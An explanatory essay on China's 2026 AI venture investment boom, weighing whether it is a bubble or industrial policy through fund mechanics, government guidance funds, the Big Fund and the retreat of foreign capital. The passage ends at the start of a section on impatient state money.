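# China's 2026 AI investment boom: industrial policy, bubble, or both

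## The argument and the finance terms needed to follow it

Chinese AI start-ups raised about 308 billion yuan (roughly $45 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Around four-fifths went to developers of large AI models and to companies in "embodied intelligence", the Chinese term for robots and other machines that AI controls. These figures come from *一线投资人与创业者匿名访谈* (2026), a set of anonymous interviews with investors and founders published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Much of the money in Chinese venture funds now comes from central and local government. Prices for the most sought-after companies multiplied within months, and people in the industry began to warn of a bubble.

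In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in August 2026, Leia Wang interpreted the same signs differently. Valuations had outrun revenues, money had crowded into a few fields, companies with no clear path to profit kept finding investors, and roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies had closed in two years. Wang thought these were more likely to be signs of industrial policy at work than of a market about to correct itself. Wang argued that the system wastes capital and looks like a bubble when judged company by company, but also builds industries that can compete worldwide. The article is a little inconsistent about how the two readings fit together. Wang first treats them as rival explanations but later says that both are true at once, which is easier to defend.

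Wang is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and researched Chinese AI investment for a master's degree at Cambridge. ChinaTalk lists Wang's post at the Centre for the Governance of AI as current, but Carnegie's biography page, *Leia Wang*, lists it among earlier jobs. The article draws on public figures about funds and deals, and on a few weeks of interviews in China with private venture capitalists, former employees of state-owned companies, financial advisers and start-up staff. Wang left nearly all the interviewees out of the text to protect them and does not say how many there were. Readers can therefore check the fund totals but have to rely largely on Wang's word about investors' motives. Huxiu's interviewers, working separately in October, heard much the same about resale, which gives that part of the account some support.

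### Beat the drum, pass the flower

One Chinese venture capitalist explained the market to Wang through a children's game, *ji gu chuan hua* ("beat the drum, pass the flower"). Players pass a flower around while someone drums, and whoever holds it when the drumming stops loses. Adults play it at banquets, where the loser has to drink. In the version on Chinese Moment, a site about Chinese customs, the drummer speeds up and slows down to unsettle the players. In TravelChinaGuide's *Chinese Drinking Game*, the drummer also sits out of sight, so the players can't see when the drumming is about to stop.

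In Chinese finance, the phrase describes a chain of buyers who each take on a risk hoping to pass it to the next. Wang found it in commentary on the 2015 bubble in mainland shares, property speculation, local governments that roll over their debts, and peer-to-peer lending. Even listed companies have used it in their risk disclosures. In the AI version, the flower is an overvalued company and the drumbeat is new fundraising. One of Huxiu's interviewees called the whole world of capital a giant version of the game.

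Keynes made nearly the same point in 1936 in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*. He compared professional investors to people playing Old Maid or Musical Chairs, who can enjoy the game even though "all the players know that it is the Old Maid which is circulating". Investors can all know that the flower is overpriced and still buy it, as long as each believes there is time to resell it.

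The comparison is inexact in two ways. A start-up, unlike the flower, may grow to be worth what investors paid, and then nobody loses. The Chinese government, which supplies much of the money, also has a stake in the result, unlike the drummer at a banquet. Wang expects it to keep the game going for as long as the game produces internationally competitive companies.

### How a venture fund prices a company and gets its money back

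Fund A is an invented example. Its limited partners, who supply the money but do not usually run the fund, promise it 200 million yuan, which is its committed capital. The general partner, which manages the fund, calls in the money as it finds suitable companies to invest in. It charges a yearly fee, commonly about 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of any profit, commonly a fifth, called carry. The fund has a fixed life, typically shorter in China than in the West, and by the end of it the general partner should have turned every stake into cash.

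Fund A finds a company called Heron. Heron, also fictional, makes robot hands, and its founders own 8 million shares. It raises money in rounds, creating and selling new shares in each one.

| Round | New shares | Price per share | Cash to Heron | Total shares | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Fund A buys | 2 million | 10 yuan | 20 million yuan | 10 million | 100 million yuan |
| 2: Fund B buys | 1 million | 50 yuan | 50 million yuan | 11 million | 550 million yuan |
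| 3, if demand holds: Fund C buys | 1 million | 100 yuan | 100 million yuan | 12 million | 1.2 billion yuan |
| 3, if demand fades: Fund C buys | 1 million | 15 yuan | 15 million yuan | 12 million | 180 million yuan |

The valuation is the latest share price times the total number of shares. After the second round, Heron is valued at 550 million yuan, although investors have put in only 70 million and only one buyer, who bought one share in eleven, has paid 50 yuan a share. Start-up valuations can move fast because one purchase reprices every share. Huxiu's *放假回来，估值又涨了* (2026) reports an example that Ni Zhengdong, founder of the investment research group Zero2IPO, gave at a conference of investors. An investor had arranged to meet a company at a valuation of 900 million yuan. By the time they met, the valuation was 3 billion, and anyone who missed that round could expect a valuation of 8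 billion in the next.

The multiplication also assumes that every share is worth what the last buyer paid, which is often untrue. Venture investors may have a right to recover their money before other shareholders if the company fails, which makes their shares worth more than a founder's. A buyer can also split a purchase between two prices. Suppose Fund B had bought 900,000 shares at 20 yuan and only 100,000 at 50. It would have paid an average of 23 yuan a share, but Heron could still have announced a valuation of 550 million yuan. Huxiu's *23岁，10万用户，估值100亿美元* (2026) describes this practice among American start-ups. Brendan Foody, co-founder of the start-up Mercor, said he had seen the venture firm Sequoia Capital do it six times in six months. A Sequoia partner objected to Foody's wording but conceded that it had happened.

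Fund A's 20 million yuan investment is now worth 100 million on paper, but Fund A has received no cash, because Fund B's money went to Heron, which will spend it on engineers and motors. To get cash, Fund A needs an exit: a stock market listing, a sale of the whole company, a sale of its shares to another investor, or a buyback by Heron. So a new round raises the paper value of existing investors' shares and adds an investor who paid the highest price, without letting anyone cash out.

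Investors track cash returns, as opposed to paper gains, with a ratio called DPI, which is the cash a fund has paid out to its limited partners divided by the cash they have paid in. If Fund A sold half its Heron shares to another investor at 40 yuan and passed on the proceeds, it would have paid out 40 million on the 20 million invested, a DPI of 2 on that one investment. Real funds have found such payouts hard to achieve. According to figures from the data firm Carta, cited by Huxiu, by early 2025 the median American venture fund that began in 2017 had paid out 0.27 of what its investors had put in. Of the ten dollar funds with the best DPI among those that began between 2015 and 2020 and invested mainly in China, only four had returned more than the original money. When an investor at a gathering held by Huxiu's interviewers in late October asked whether anyone in the room had ever seen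 carry, it took a few seconds for somebody to answer, and the answer was "maybe".

Most of the exits that do happen are stock market listings. Huxiu counts 2,503 exits in the first half of 2026, including 1,732 through listings and 368 through mergers and acquisitions. The whole chain therefore depends on new companies being able to list.

The fund's limited life adds a deadline. Liu Yi'ang, a partner at the venture firm CCV, told the China Securities Journal that an idea that takes ten years to prove may be a bad investment for a fund even if it is right (Wang Xueqing 2026, *一级市场现繁荣周期 超级回报从何而来*). In the same report on the year's outsized returns, Liu Jie of Chaoxi Capital warned that late investors in a popular field can become the exit for earlier ones.

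If demand fades and Fund C will pay only 15 yuan a share, Fund B's 50 million yuan investment is worth 15 million. Fund A, which paid 10 yuan, still shows a gain. The loss falls on the latest buyer, Fund B, and therefore on its limited partners. If one of them is a city government, it loses public money. Heron may have signed a redemption clause, which obliges a company and often its founder to buy back an investor's stake with interest if the company misses a target. If so, Fund B can try to push the loss onto the founder. If Heron had listed on the stock exchange before demand faded, members of the public would hold the shares.

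### What a bubble is and what industrial policy is

The fundamental value of a share is what all its future payouts are worth today, discounted for the wait. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) gives the standard definition of a bubble as a price above fundamental value because the current owners believe they can resell for even more. Suppose a company called Heron will pay its owners 10 million yuan a year forever and investors want a 10% return. Its fundamental value is 10 million divided by 0.10, or 100 million yuan. If the company trades at 150 million because its owners expect to resell for more, the bubble is the extra 50 million.

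That 50 million brings in no payouts, so investors' return on it has to come from growth. With no risk of collapse, it must grow 10% a year. The higher the risk, the faster it must grow to keep investors in. If it has a one-in-five chance of vanishing each year, it must grow 37.5% in every year it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.10. In general, the bubble part has to grow by a factor of (1 + *r*)/*π* each year it survives, where *r* is the return investors want and *π* is the chance that the bubble lasts another year.

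Investors can have reason to buy an asset even when they know it is overpriced. If they all knew when the price would collapse, nobody would overpay on the last day, so nobody would overpay the day before, and so on back to the beginning, and the bubble could not start. But in a 2003 model by Brunnermeier and the economist Dilip Abreu, investors notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many others noticed first. Selling early means missing further gains, so even well-informed investors stay in, as American hedge funds did with technology shares between 1998 and 2000. Fund managers have a further reason to stay in, because they share in the gains on other people's money but not in the losses. A founder told Huxiu that a junior investor who gets ten deals as far as a preliminary offer has earned the year's pay, whatever happens to the companies.

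Not all economists define a bubble this way. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) quotes different definitions, each presented as what "most economists" think. The difference matters when a buyer has no plan to resell, such as a city government that knowingly overpays for Heron shares because it wants a factory and the jobs. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, defines a bubble only by the gap between price and expected payouts, so by that definition the city has helped to make one. By Brunnermeier's definition it has not, because the price does not depend on hopes of resale. A private fund that buys alongside the city, counting on it to pay for the next round, is in a bubble by either definition.

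Industrial policy is state action to change what an economy produces, through subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans, protected markets or shares in companies. For AI, the Chinese state has relied heavily on buying shares through government guidance funds. The state sets up these funds to serve industrial goals, and they usually invest in companies through other funds. Wang lists the goals as developing new strategic technologies, upgrading existing industry and relying less on foreign suppliers. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents the funds as part of China's pursuit of global leadership in AI.

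"Bubble" refers to prices, and "industrial policy" refers to who is acting and what they want. Either can occur without the other. American internet shares lost more than three-quarters of their value in 2000, and no state plan had driven them up. A state fund that buys into a chip plant at a price the plant's later profits justify is conducting industrial policy without a bubble. A state that puts money into a field faster than companies can use it may well produce both. Liu Yi'ang, who invests in AI and robots, thinks a moderate bubble does some good because it draws money and talent to an industry and speeds its growth, though excessive valuations misdirect resources. Brunnermeier's lecture slides on past bubbles likewise start from an innovation that justifies part of the price rise.

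### What evidence would bear on each

Nobody can observe fundamental value directly. *Why Bubbles Occur* calls it difficult, "if not downright impossible", to infer even for a house, and it is surely harder for a three-year-old robot company. A later crash does not settle whether prices were too high. The same article reports that Greenwood and colleagues found 40 steep booms in American industry share prices from 1928 to 2012. Prices fell by at least 40% within two years in 21 of them and kept rising in the other 19, by an average of 46% over two years. The fall in Chinese technology shares that began in the summer of 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a bubble than it looks.

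Heavy losses at a company prove little. An investor in the memory-chip maker CXMT told Wang Xueqing that the company had once lost almost 20 billion yuan in a year. It looked like a failure over three to five years but turned out to be a success over ten.

The reasons buyers give are better evidence, because the standard definition of a bubble depends on them. Huxiu concludes from its interviews that when an AI company needs several rounds of funding, finding someone to fund the next round matters more than whether the current investment was right. That comes close to the definition, though it also describes any young company that will run out of cash without new investors. A rough test in Huxiu's report on valuations is whether any large company would buy the whole firm at the current price. If none would, the price probably depends on further rounds.

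To judge the role of industrial policy, we need to know whether state money and state signals changed what companies did. A surge in investment just after an official document names a sector suggests that they did, as do contract terms requiring a company to bring investment to the locality that funded it. Crowding alone shows little, because it also happens without guidance funds to steer investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no such funds behind them, took about 43% of all the money that start-ups worldwide raised in the first half of 2026, according to the data firm Crunchbase. Wang's larger claim, that the policy builds industries, is even harder to test, because it requires comparing China's output, costs and exports with what they would have been without the state's money.

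How state investors act after a company fails may be the strongest evidence of their motives. A government that mainly wanted to build an industry can write off its loss on one company. If it instead pursues the founder for its money plus interest, either it was also counting on a financial return or its officials feared being blamed for losing public funds.

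## How government guidance funds became investors in AI, 2002 to 2023

China's first government guidance fund opened in 2002 in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, to finance young companies that had trouble raising money elsewhere. Shenzhen, Shanghai and a few other places followed, but for more than ten years most local governments had little need for such funds. A city that wanted a factory could refund the company's taxes, pay it a subsidy or sell it land cheaply. These methods were simpler and quicker than a fund, which needed specialists and took years to produce results. Lin Zhifan and Tang Zishen (2026) tell this history in *政府投资基金*, a review of the funds in a Chinese economics journal.

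In 2005 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, issued a three-paragraph decree allowing national and local governments to set up guidance funds. Under a 2008 decree, the funds were not to make venture investments themselves. Later rules steered them towards strategic industries and early-stage companies, according to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023).

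In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered local governments to stop handing out irregular tax breaks, subsidies and cheap land. Officials still wanted factories, which brought tax revenue, jobs and promotions. Guidance funds let them keep competing for companies within the new rules. More than 400 funds opened in 2016, nearly four-fifths of them at city or county level. The combined fundraising target of each year's new funds rose from 46 billion yuan in 2013 to almost 3 trillion in 2016.

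Lin and Tang think the funds replaced the forbidden incentives. They show that, relative to GDP, the provinces that issued the most documents about attracting investment also set up the most funds. Some of that correlation may come from dividing both figures by GDP, which raises both for any province with a small economy. The timing of the boom is better evidence. Beraja and colleagues add other causes, such as fairly loose limits on spending through funds and rivalry among local officials. They count an average of 238 new local funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and 115 a year from 2019, after economic growth slowed and regulation tightened.

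### The 2017 AI plan

Government guidance funds were already in place when the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the plan as new in that it directed an existing system of state funds toward AI. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and competed to become national centres. Because governments had set up funds all over the country, AI money could also reach inland regions with few private investors.

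Some of those regions had few AI companies to invest in. A market research firm reported that many local governments had "jumped on the bandwagon" of AI funds anyway, and that some managers then picked projects that barely qualified. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, quotes the report.

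The 2017 plan probably strengthened a shift that had already begun. Beraja and colleagues find that guidance funds' own AI investment had been growing steadily since 2015. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but those figures include private and foreign money.

### One yuan's route from a city budget to a start-up

Suppose a city wants an AI industry. Its finance bureau takes one yuan from tax revenue, land sales or the earnings of state-owned companies and promises it to a new guidance fund. City leaders set the fund's purpose and fundraising target. The bureau usually pays the money in stages, as the fund finds investments.

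The city wants other investors to help fill the fund. Most sponsors aim to supply 20% to 30% of the money and raise the rest from what Chinese officials call social capital. Many of these investors are state-owned companies and state banks, although the term suggests private ones. To attract them, the city may give up some of its return or agree to absorb their losses. The general partner may be a company that the government created, an existing state investment company or a hired professional firm. Beraja and colleagues describe a more state-heavy arrangement, in which a government agency acts as general partner and supplies most of the money. Practice probably varied a good deal from place to place.

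The guidance fund then chooses managers for sub-funds, usually through an open competition. It normally supplies no more than 20% to 30% of a sub-fund and leaves the manager to raise the rest. The contract may require key staff to stay, require the manager to invest some of its own money, and prohibit certain investments. It also commonly includes a reinvestment requirement (*fan tou*), under which the sub-fund must invest between 0.5 and 2 yuan in the city for every yuan the city's fund put in. If the guidance fund supplied a quarter of the sub-fund, this means investing between an eighth and half of the sub-fund's money in the city. Strict contracts count only investments in locally registered companies, while looser ones also count investments in companies from elsewhere that open a subsidiary, pay taxes or hire people there.

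The sub-fund's manager then finds a start-up, negotiates a price and takes the deal to an investment committee. Officials can intervene at this point, although the state is in principle a passive investor. Zero2IPO reported in 2019 that finance departments or the agencies that supervise state assets observed decisions at 31% of guidance funds, had final approval at 29% and held seats on the investment committee at 25%. Wang writes that some state investors require the sub-fund's manager to clear every decision with them, and that some veto companies or choose them outright. The start-up may also have to move to the city or build a plant there before it gets the money.

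If a city supplies a quarter of a guidance fund, and that fund supplies a quarter of a sub-fund, one yuan of public money becomes four yuan in the guidance fund and sixteen in the sub-fund. The actual multiple seems to be much lower. *政府引导基金的抉与择*, by the brokerage analysts Wei Wei, Chen Xiao and colleagues (2024), puts it at about four across both layers. State companies and banks supply part of the extra three yuan, so each yuan from the city attracts less than three yuan of private money.

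A guidance fund can also buy shares in a company directly instead of going through a sub-fund. Beraja and colleagues calculate that 73% of the money went through other funds first. Lin and Tang report that direct investment has recently become more common because local governments want more control over where companies locate.

If the start-up fails and no redemption clause shifts the loss to its founder, the sub-fund's investors share the loss according to their stakes. The guidance fund's portion falls on the city and on the state companies and banks that invested in it. If the city promised to cover its partners' losses, it pays their share as well.

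State companies have a political reason to accept this risk. A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues said that a state investor that loses money in a guidance fund faces little political risk because it was following government policy, whereas it has to take the blame for losses in a commercial fund. Local officials did not have the same protection. An investment executive told Wei and colleagues that during Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, local governments liked to boast about a fund's target but held back from large investments that might get them accused of losing state assets.

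### How large the funds are

Published totals for guidance funds differ by trillions of yuan, mostly because they measure different things. Wang's figure of 7.7 trillion yuan, from Zero2IPO, is the total registered capital of 2,178 funds at the end of 2024. It counts committed capital and includes 155 public-private partnerships that build infrastructure. These partnerships average about 8 billion yuan each, against 3 billion for the other funds, and have little to do with start-ups. The total for the other 2,023 funds, 6.44 trillion yuan, is therefore the better figure for a discussion of AI.

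Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金*, cites a lower figure of about 4.5 trillion yuan under management in June 2024, from He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body. Much of the difference may be capital that investors had committed but not yet paid in.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Number of funds | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed capital, all guidance funds | 7.7 trillion yuan | 2,178 | End of 2024 | Wang |
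| Committed capital without infrastructure partnerships | 6.44 trillion yuan | 2,023 | End of 2024 | Wang |
| Fundraising target of the same funds | 10.39 trillion yuan | 2,023 | End of 2024 | Wang |
| Money under management | About 4.5 trillion yuan | Over 2,000 | June 2024 | Yang |
| "Invested", also called "total capital" | $912 billion | 1,863 | Mid-2023 | Beraja and colleagues |
| Money raised | 4.76 trillion yuan | 1,741 | March 2020 | Luong and colleagues |

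The $912 billion is the hardest to interpret. Beraja and colleagues say in their introduction that the funds invested this amount in the decade to mid-2023, but in their description of the data they call it the funds' total capital. It is close to the 6.44 trillion yuan (about $895 billion) of committed capital, so it may not be money that companies received. Their AI figures also suggest that less than $912 billion was invested. They say that AI companies got $184 billion, or 23% of the total invested, which implies a total of about $800 billion. Even that is well above 4.5 trillion yuan (a little over $600 billion). One possible reason is that tracing the money through sub-funds also counts what other investors put into them.

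### Missed targets and idle money

By March 2020 the funds had raised only 43% of their 11 trillion yuan target. To find out why, Luong and colleagues studied hundreds of Chinese documents, mostly from 2014 to 2020, including audits, official statements, interviews and press reports. They found that local governments had announced funds they could not afford. One management company had signed a contract to run a 10 billion yuan fund, but it collapsed because the government did not have the money. Private investors also disliked the long waits and low returns of the projects the funds were supposed to favour.

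Wei and colleagues found that only 26% of 1,849 funds had reached their fundraising target by the end of 2021. Another 61% were still raising money, and some may have reached their target later. Interviews the researchers conducted in Beijing suggest that the best private managers mostly stayed away because they could raise money without accepting a city's conditions. Weaker managers were more interested but had trouble attracting other investors. Turnover among local leaders made things worse, because new leaders did not want to answer for a predecessor's fund and preferred to start another.

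A 2016 government audit of 235 funds in 16 provinces produced a 15% figure that can be read in two ways. Wei and colleagues take it to mean that private capital made up 15% of the money raised. The translation in Luong and colleagues can also mean that only 15% of the funds had raised any outside money. Either reading suggests that the funds attracted little of the private capital they were meant to draw in.

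The share of the money that sat idle is less certain. Wei and colleagues found investments by only 34% of the funds. That seems too low, because Beraja and colleagues linked a similar number of funds to more than 45,000 companies. The most likely explanation is that Wei and colleagues relied on Zero2IPO's database, which can miss deals, while Beraja and colleagues also searched the national company register. State auditors found that six of the 36 funds they checked had never invested, a share that seems more believable than the 66% for which Wei and colleagues found no investments.

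When guidance funds did spend their money, they often chose safe investments. In 2018, only about a quarter of their investments were in seed or start-up stage companies, while 31% were in mature ones. Caixin Global (2020) reported that much of the capital had gone to established companies that could easily raise money elsewhere. In Shandong, auditors found that funds had put nearly 2 billion yuan into loans and financial products. In Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects that one sub-fund backed fell short of expectations, and eight were in court by the time the fund withdrew.

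Even so, Luong and colleagues concluded that guidance funds were very likely better than what the government would otherwise have used, such as cash handouts or direct state ownership. They thought funds did best where officials tolerated some risk and let professional managers choose the investments.

### Which AI companies the state chose

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Beraja and colleagues, who used company registration records to identify the holdings of 1,863 guidance funds. When a fund held a stake in another fund, they traced that fund's holdings too, continuing through four layers until they had matched over 90% of the money to operating companies. They also collected data on about 331,000 investments by private funds for comparison.

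They identified AI companies by searching the business descriptions in the register for words such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" and "automation". This gave them 1.4 million AI firms, far more than most people would count, because companies write their own descriptions and many firms that sell automation equipment do no AI research. The guidance funds invested in 9,623 of these firms between 2000 and 2023.

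State funds put 23% of their money into AI, and private funds put in a similar share, 21%. These shares alone don't show whether both saw the same opportunities or private investors were following the state's lead.

Private and state funds chose different companies. Beraja and colleagues counted the major AI software products each firm had made. At the time of investment, the average firm chosen by private funds had made three times as many as the average firm chosen by state funds. The state-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, though the privately backed firms still had more software in total.

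Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point. For example, a firm that goes from 2 products to 12 has grown 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 has grown 400% but added more than twice as many products. The funds also did not choose firms at random, and may have picked ones that were about to grow anyway or that later received other help from the same local government. Still, firms with state money produced substantially more than firms without any venture funding, even after Beraja and colleagues allowed for initial differences. This is some evidence against the view that the funds simply wasted the money or gave it to officials' friends.

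Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 had money from both state and private funds, and the state invested first in about 71% of these. This does not prove that state investment attracted private money, since private funds may simply prefer to invest at a later stage. But Beraja and colleagues found that private investment was much more likely to follow when a state fund had bought shares in the company directly than when state money had come through another fund. The difference was largest for companies that had produced little software. The researchers infer that private investors responded more to the state's choice of company than to the state's money.

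How private investors interpreted that choice matters greatly for Wang's argument. They may have thought that state backing would bring permits, contracts and other advantages, which would raise the company's future profits and so its fundamental value. Or they may have expected the state to pay a higher price in the next round, in which case they were playing the flower game. The study cannot separate these motives. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that private investors may also have wanted political connections or a share in corrupt deals.

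The study also provides very little evidence about returns. A count of software products does not show what anyone would pay for the company, how much cash the funds got back, or what the same money would have achieved as research grants or tax cuts. Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to judge whether the innovation justified the investment. Lin and Tang come somewhat closer to measuring returns by looking at completed exits, and find that central and western provinces, which relied heavily on funds after 2014, had few exits and low returns. Completed exits leave out the companies that funds have been unable to sell, so the true results may well be worse.

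### What private fund managers thought of state money

If the state chooses companies well, private fund managers should welcome it as an investor. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested this in *Investing with the Government*, using a field experiment from late 2019. Working with Zero2IPO, they asked 688 fund management firms to rate 20 invented profiles of potential limited partners from 1 to 10. They randomly varied the investors' characteristics, including size, location and whether they had government ties. The managers knew the profiles were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

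On average, government ties lowered a profile's rating by 0.11 points. Colonnelli and colleagues compared this with how much managers valued a large investor and concluded that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid the ties. Still, the effect is small relative to the ratings' standard deviation of 2 points. The average preference was mild, and many managers would presumably have accepted money from an investor with government ties.

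The effect also varied widely by level of government. Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.33 points and ties to a provincial government by 0.11. Ties to a local government raised it slightly, though the increase could easily be due to chance. Local governments can speed up permits and cut taxes, which probably makes up for some of the interference. Since most guidance funds are local, the experiment is weaker evidence against them than its headline result suggests. The dislike came entirely from private managers and was strongest among those with the best records, which fits what Wei and colleagues heard in Beijing.

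The researchers and Zero2IPO questioned 361 of the managers again in 2021. The managers' main complaint about state investment was political interference in decisions, according to *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy. The main attraction of state investment was support from local government.

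Other investors, by contrast, favored managers who already had government investors. When Colonnelli and colleagues reversed the experiment and asked 312 limited partners to rate managers, this raised a manager's rating more than any other factor. A manager could therefore dislike the state's conditions and still want it as an investor, because its participation made the rest of the money easier to raise.

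Colonnelli and colleagues also compared returns at real management firms. Those with some state ownership reported typical annual returns of about 23%, against 31% for private ones, and the gap remained after adjusting for size and location. These figures are self-reported, and such returns often include unrealized gains. One would also expect lower returns from managers who have to serve a city's industrial goals as well as make money. The figures do not show whether the city gained enough factories and jobs to make up the difference.

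### The Big Fund

The best-known national guidance fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, invests in the semiconductors that AI depends on. The government launched it in 2014. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). That makes about 687 billion yuan in ten years. Unlike most local funds, it raised money easily, and its first phase exceeded its target of 120 billion yuan.

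Nearly all of that money seems to have come from the state. Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* lists private investors among the contributors to the first phase. But a 2018 Chinese commentary, translated by Luong and colleagues, says that no private capital took part. It names the main shareholders, including the Ministry of Finance with 26%, an arm of the China Development Bank with 23% and the state tobacco company with 14%. The shareholders it names hold only 78% of the fund, so a few small private stakes are possible, but this list is more convincing than Asia Society's general statement.

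By 2019 about two-thirds of the first phase's money had gone to chip manufacturing and the rest to design, materials, packaging and equipment. The fund backed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker; YMTC, which makes memory chips; and NAURA and Piotech, which supply chipmaking equipment. The second phase focused more on equipment, including etching and testing machines, as American sanctions made foreign supplies less reliable.

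Wei and colleagues call the Big Fund one of the most successful guidance funds and cite a broker's figure of a 125% return between 2014 and 2019. The fund had put 31.3 billion yuan into 19 listed companies, so part of the return may have come from shares that had risen in price but had not yet been sold. It is also a single fund with the central government's full support, so its return is weak evidence of how the average city's fund performed.

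The Diplomat (2024) mentions corruption scandals and poor investment choices in the Big Fund's second phase, and Caixin Global (2024) describes the third phase as a reset after corruption investigations. The scandals show that supervision was weak, but they do not establish what share of the money was lost, or whether SMIC and YMTC would have grown as much without the fund.

All 19 investors in the third phase were state entities. The Ministry of Finance held the largest stake, and the big state banks also invested. The government did not bring in private investors to impose more discipline, so the Chinese public will bear nearly all of the loss if the chip companies do poorly.

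## How private money left and pressure to exit grew, 2018 to 2024

In 2018, deals that included a foreign investor made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture investment. By 2023 the share was about 20%, according to Wang. Both figures overstate foreign investors' share of the money, because a deal counts in full even if a foreign fund supplied only a small part of it. Start-ups with an offshore holding company, the structure foreign investors usually prefer, also fell from 48% of the law firm Han Kun's deals in 2019 to 26% in 2024 (汉坤, 2026).

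Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs had financed the first Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The investors put money in by stages, took large risks and relied heavily on foreign listings to get their money back. Between 2018 and 2024, new rules in China and the United States undermined that way of investing. Chinese private funds could not replace the foreign money because they were losing their own main source of capital.

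### Why private investors withdrew

Chinese banks sold ordinary savers wealth management products, some of which matured within months, and passed part of the money through trust companies or brokers into funds that needed it for years. The banks repaid one group of savers with money from the next. In April 2018 regulators required any product holding unlisted shares to run at least until the date it could sell them, and restricted layering one product inside another. Few savers wanted to lock up their money for seven years. Wang calls these products the largest source of domestic private funding, so the rules probably hurt Chinese venture funds more than any later measure did.

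The 2021 campaign against technology companies reduced the returns investors could expect from successful start-ups. Regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, then pursued Tencent, Meituan and others. An investor in a young internet company now had to consider that the state might cut its profits once it grew large. The campaign also weakened Alibaba and Tencent, two of the most important buyers of stakes in start-ups.

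The ride-hailing company DiDi showed that even a completed listing might not be safe. It began trading in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later China's internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review of the company and then ordered app stores to remove its apps. DiDi left the New York exchange the following year.

American law added a second threat to US listings. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 allowed the United States to remove a company from its exchanges if American inspectors could not examine its auditor's work for several years in a row. China had long refused them access. The inspectors obtained access in 2022 and the mass delisting never happened, so Wang slightly overstates the effect in writing that the threat ended US listings as a viable option. Chinese approval later became an obstacle too. According to the law firm Zhong Lun (中伦, 2026), China's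 securities regulator has cleared markedly fewer US listings since 2025.

In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies. The resulting rule, which took effect in January 2025, bans some investments and requires investors to report others. How the rule treats an AI investment depends on what the system is for and how much computing power was used to train it. Americans may not fund a company that develops AI for military use, for example, or one that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. An American pension fund can still invest in a Chinese venture fund if the venture fund promises in writing not to use the pension fund's money for banned deals.

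The order cannot explain much of the fall in foreign participation to 20%, because most of 2023 had passed before Biden signed it. It may have had more effect on dollar funds, whose share of Chinese venture fundraising fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. Many international firms had split off or shrunk their Chinese businesses before the rule came into force. But they also had fewer ways to sell their holdings, and nobody seems to have separated the effect of the order from the effect of fewer exits.

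The use of dollars declined more slowly in deals than in fundraising. About a third of Han Kun's deals in 2025 were still in dollars. Funds that had raised money earlier were still spending it, and a tenth of the firm's deals involved companies that operated mainly in the United States.

In August 2023, China's securities regulator slowed new listings on the mainland to support falling share prices, which restricted investors' last important way to cash out. About 100 companies listed there in 2024, compared with more than 300 the year before. By then venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade. Listings reopened for AI companies in 2026, too late for many funds that had to return money in 2024.

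### How much of the market the state took over

State-owned capital supplied 82% of new limited partner contributions in 2024, according to Wang. Cao Huitao, an executive at the technology investor Xike Holdings, puts the share at 84.5%, citing Zero2IPO, in an essay for the magazine Caijing, *万亿创投基金到期大考，如何化解对赌困局？* (2026).

State-affiliated investors already dominated the market in 2021, before DiDi left New York. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports figures from the data firm Zerone that put their share of tracked commitments at just under 79% in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025. These figures may overstate the state's role, since Cao describes Zerone's similar figure for institutional investors in 2024 as covering companies in which the state owns only a minority stake.

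The state's share of funding can rise without any increase in state money if other investors cut back. If the state puts in 80 yuan and others put in 40, the state's share is 67%. If the others then put in only 18 while the state still puts in 80, its share rises to 82%. This probably explains part of the increase up to 2024.

The state is also less prominent when one counts deals instead of money promised to funds. Nearly 40% of the deals that the law firm Han Kun handled in 2025 included an investor with state or government ties, as did more than half of its deals in companies with an onshore structure. These figures cover only one firm's clients, and the count of state investors may omit state-funded venture firms under private management. For a private manager raising a new fund, however, the state's share of limited partner money matters more. The state supplied four-fifths of that money,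 so very few managers could refuse its terms.

### Why long-term state money turns impatient

In April 2024 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for more patient capital, meaning long-term money that can bear risk and the failure of individual projects. The state often isn't an ideal source of such capital, even though it has factories to build and doesn't need quick profits. Wang explains why by tracing the money down through the funds.

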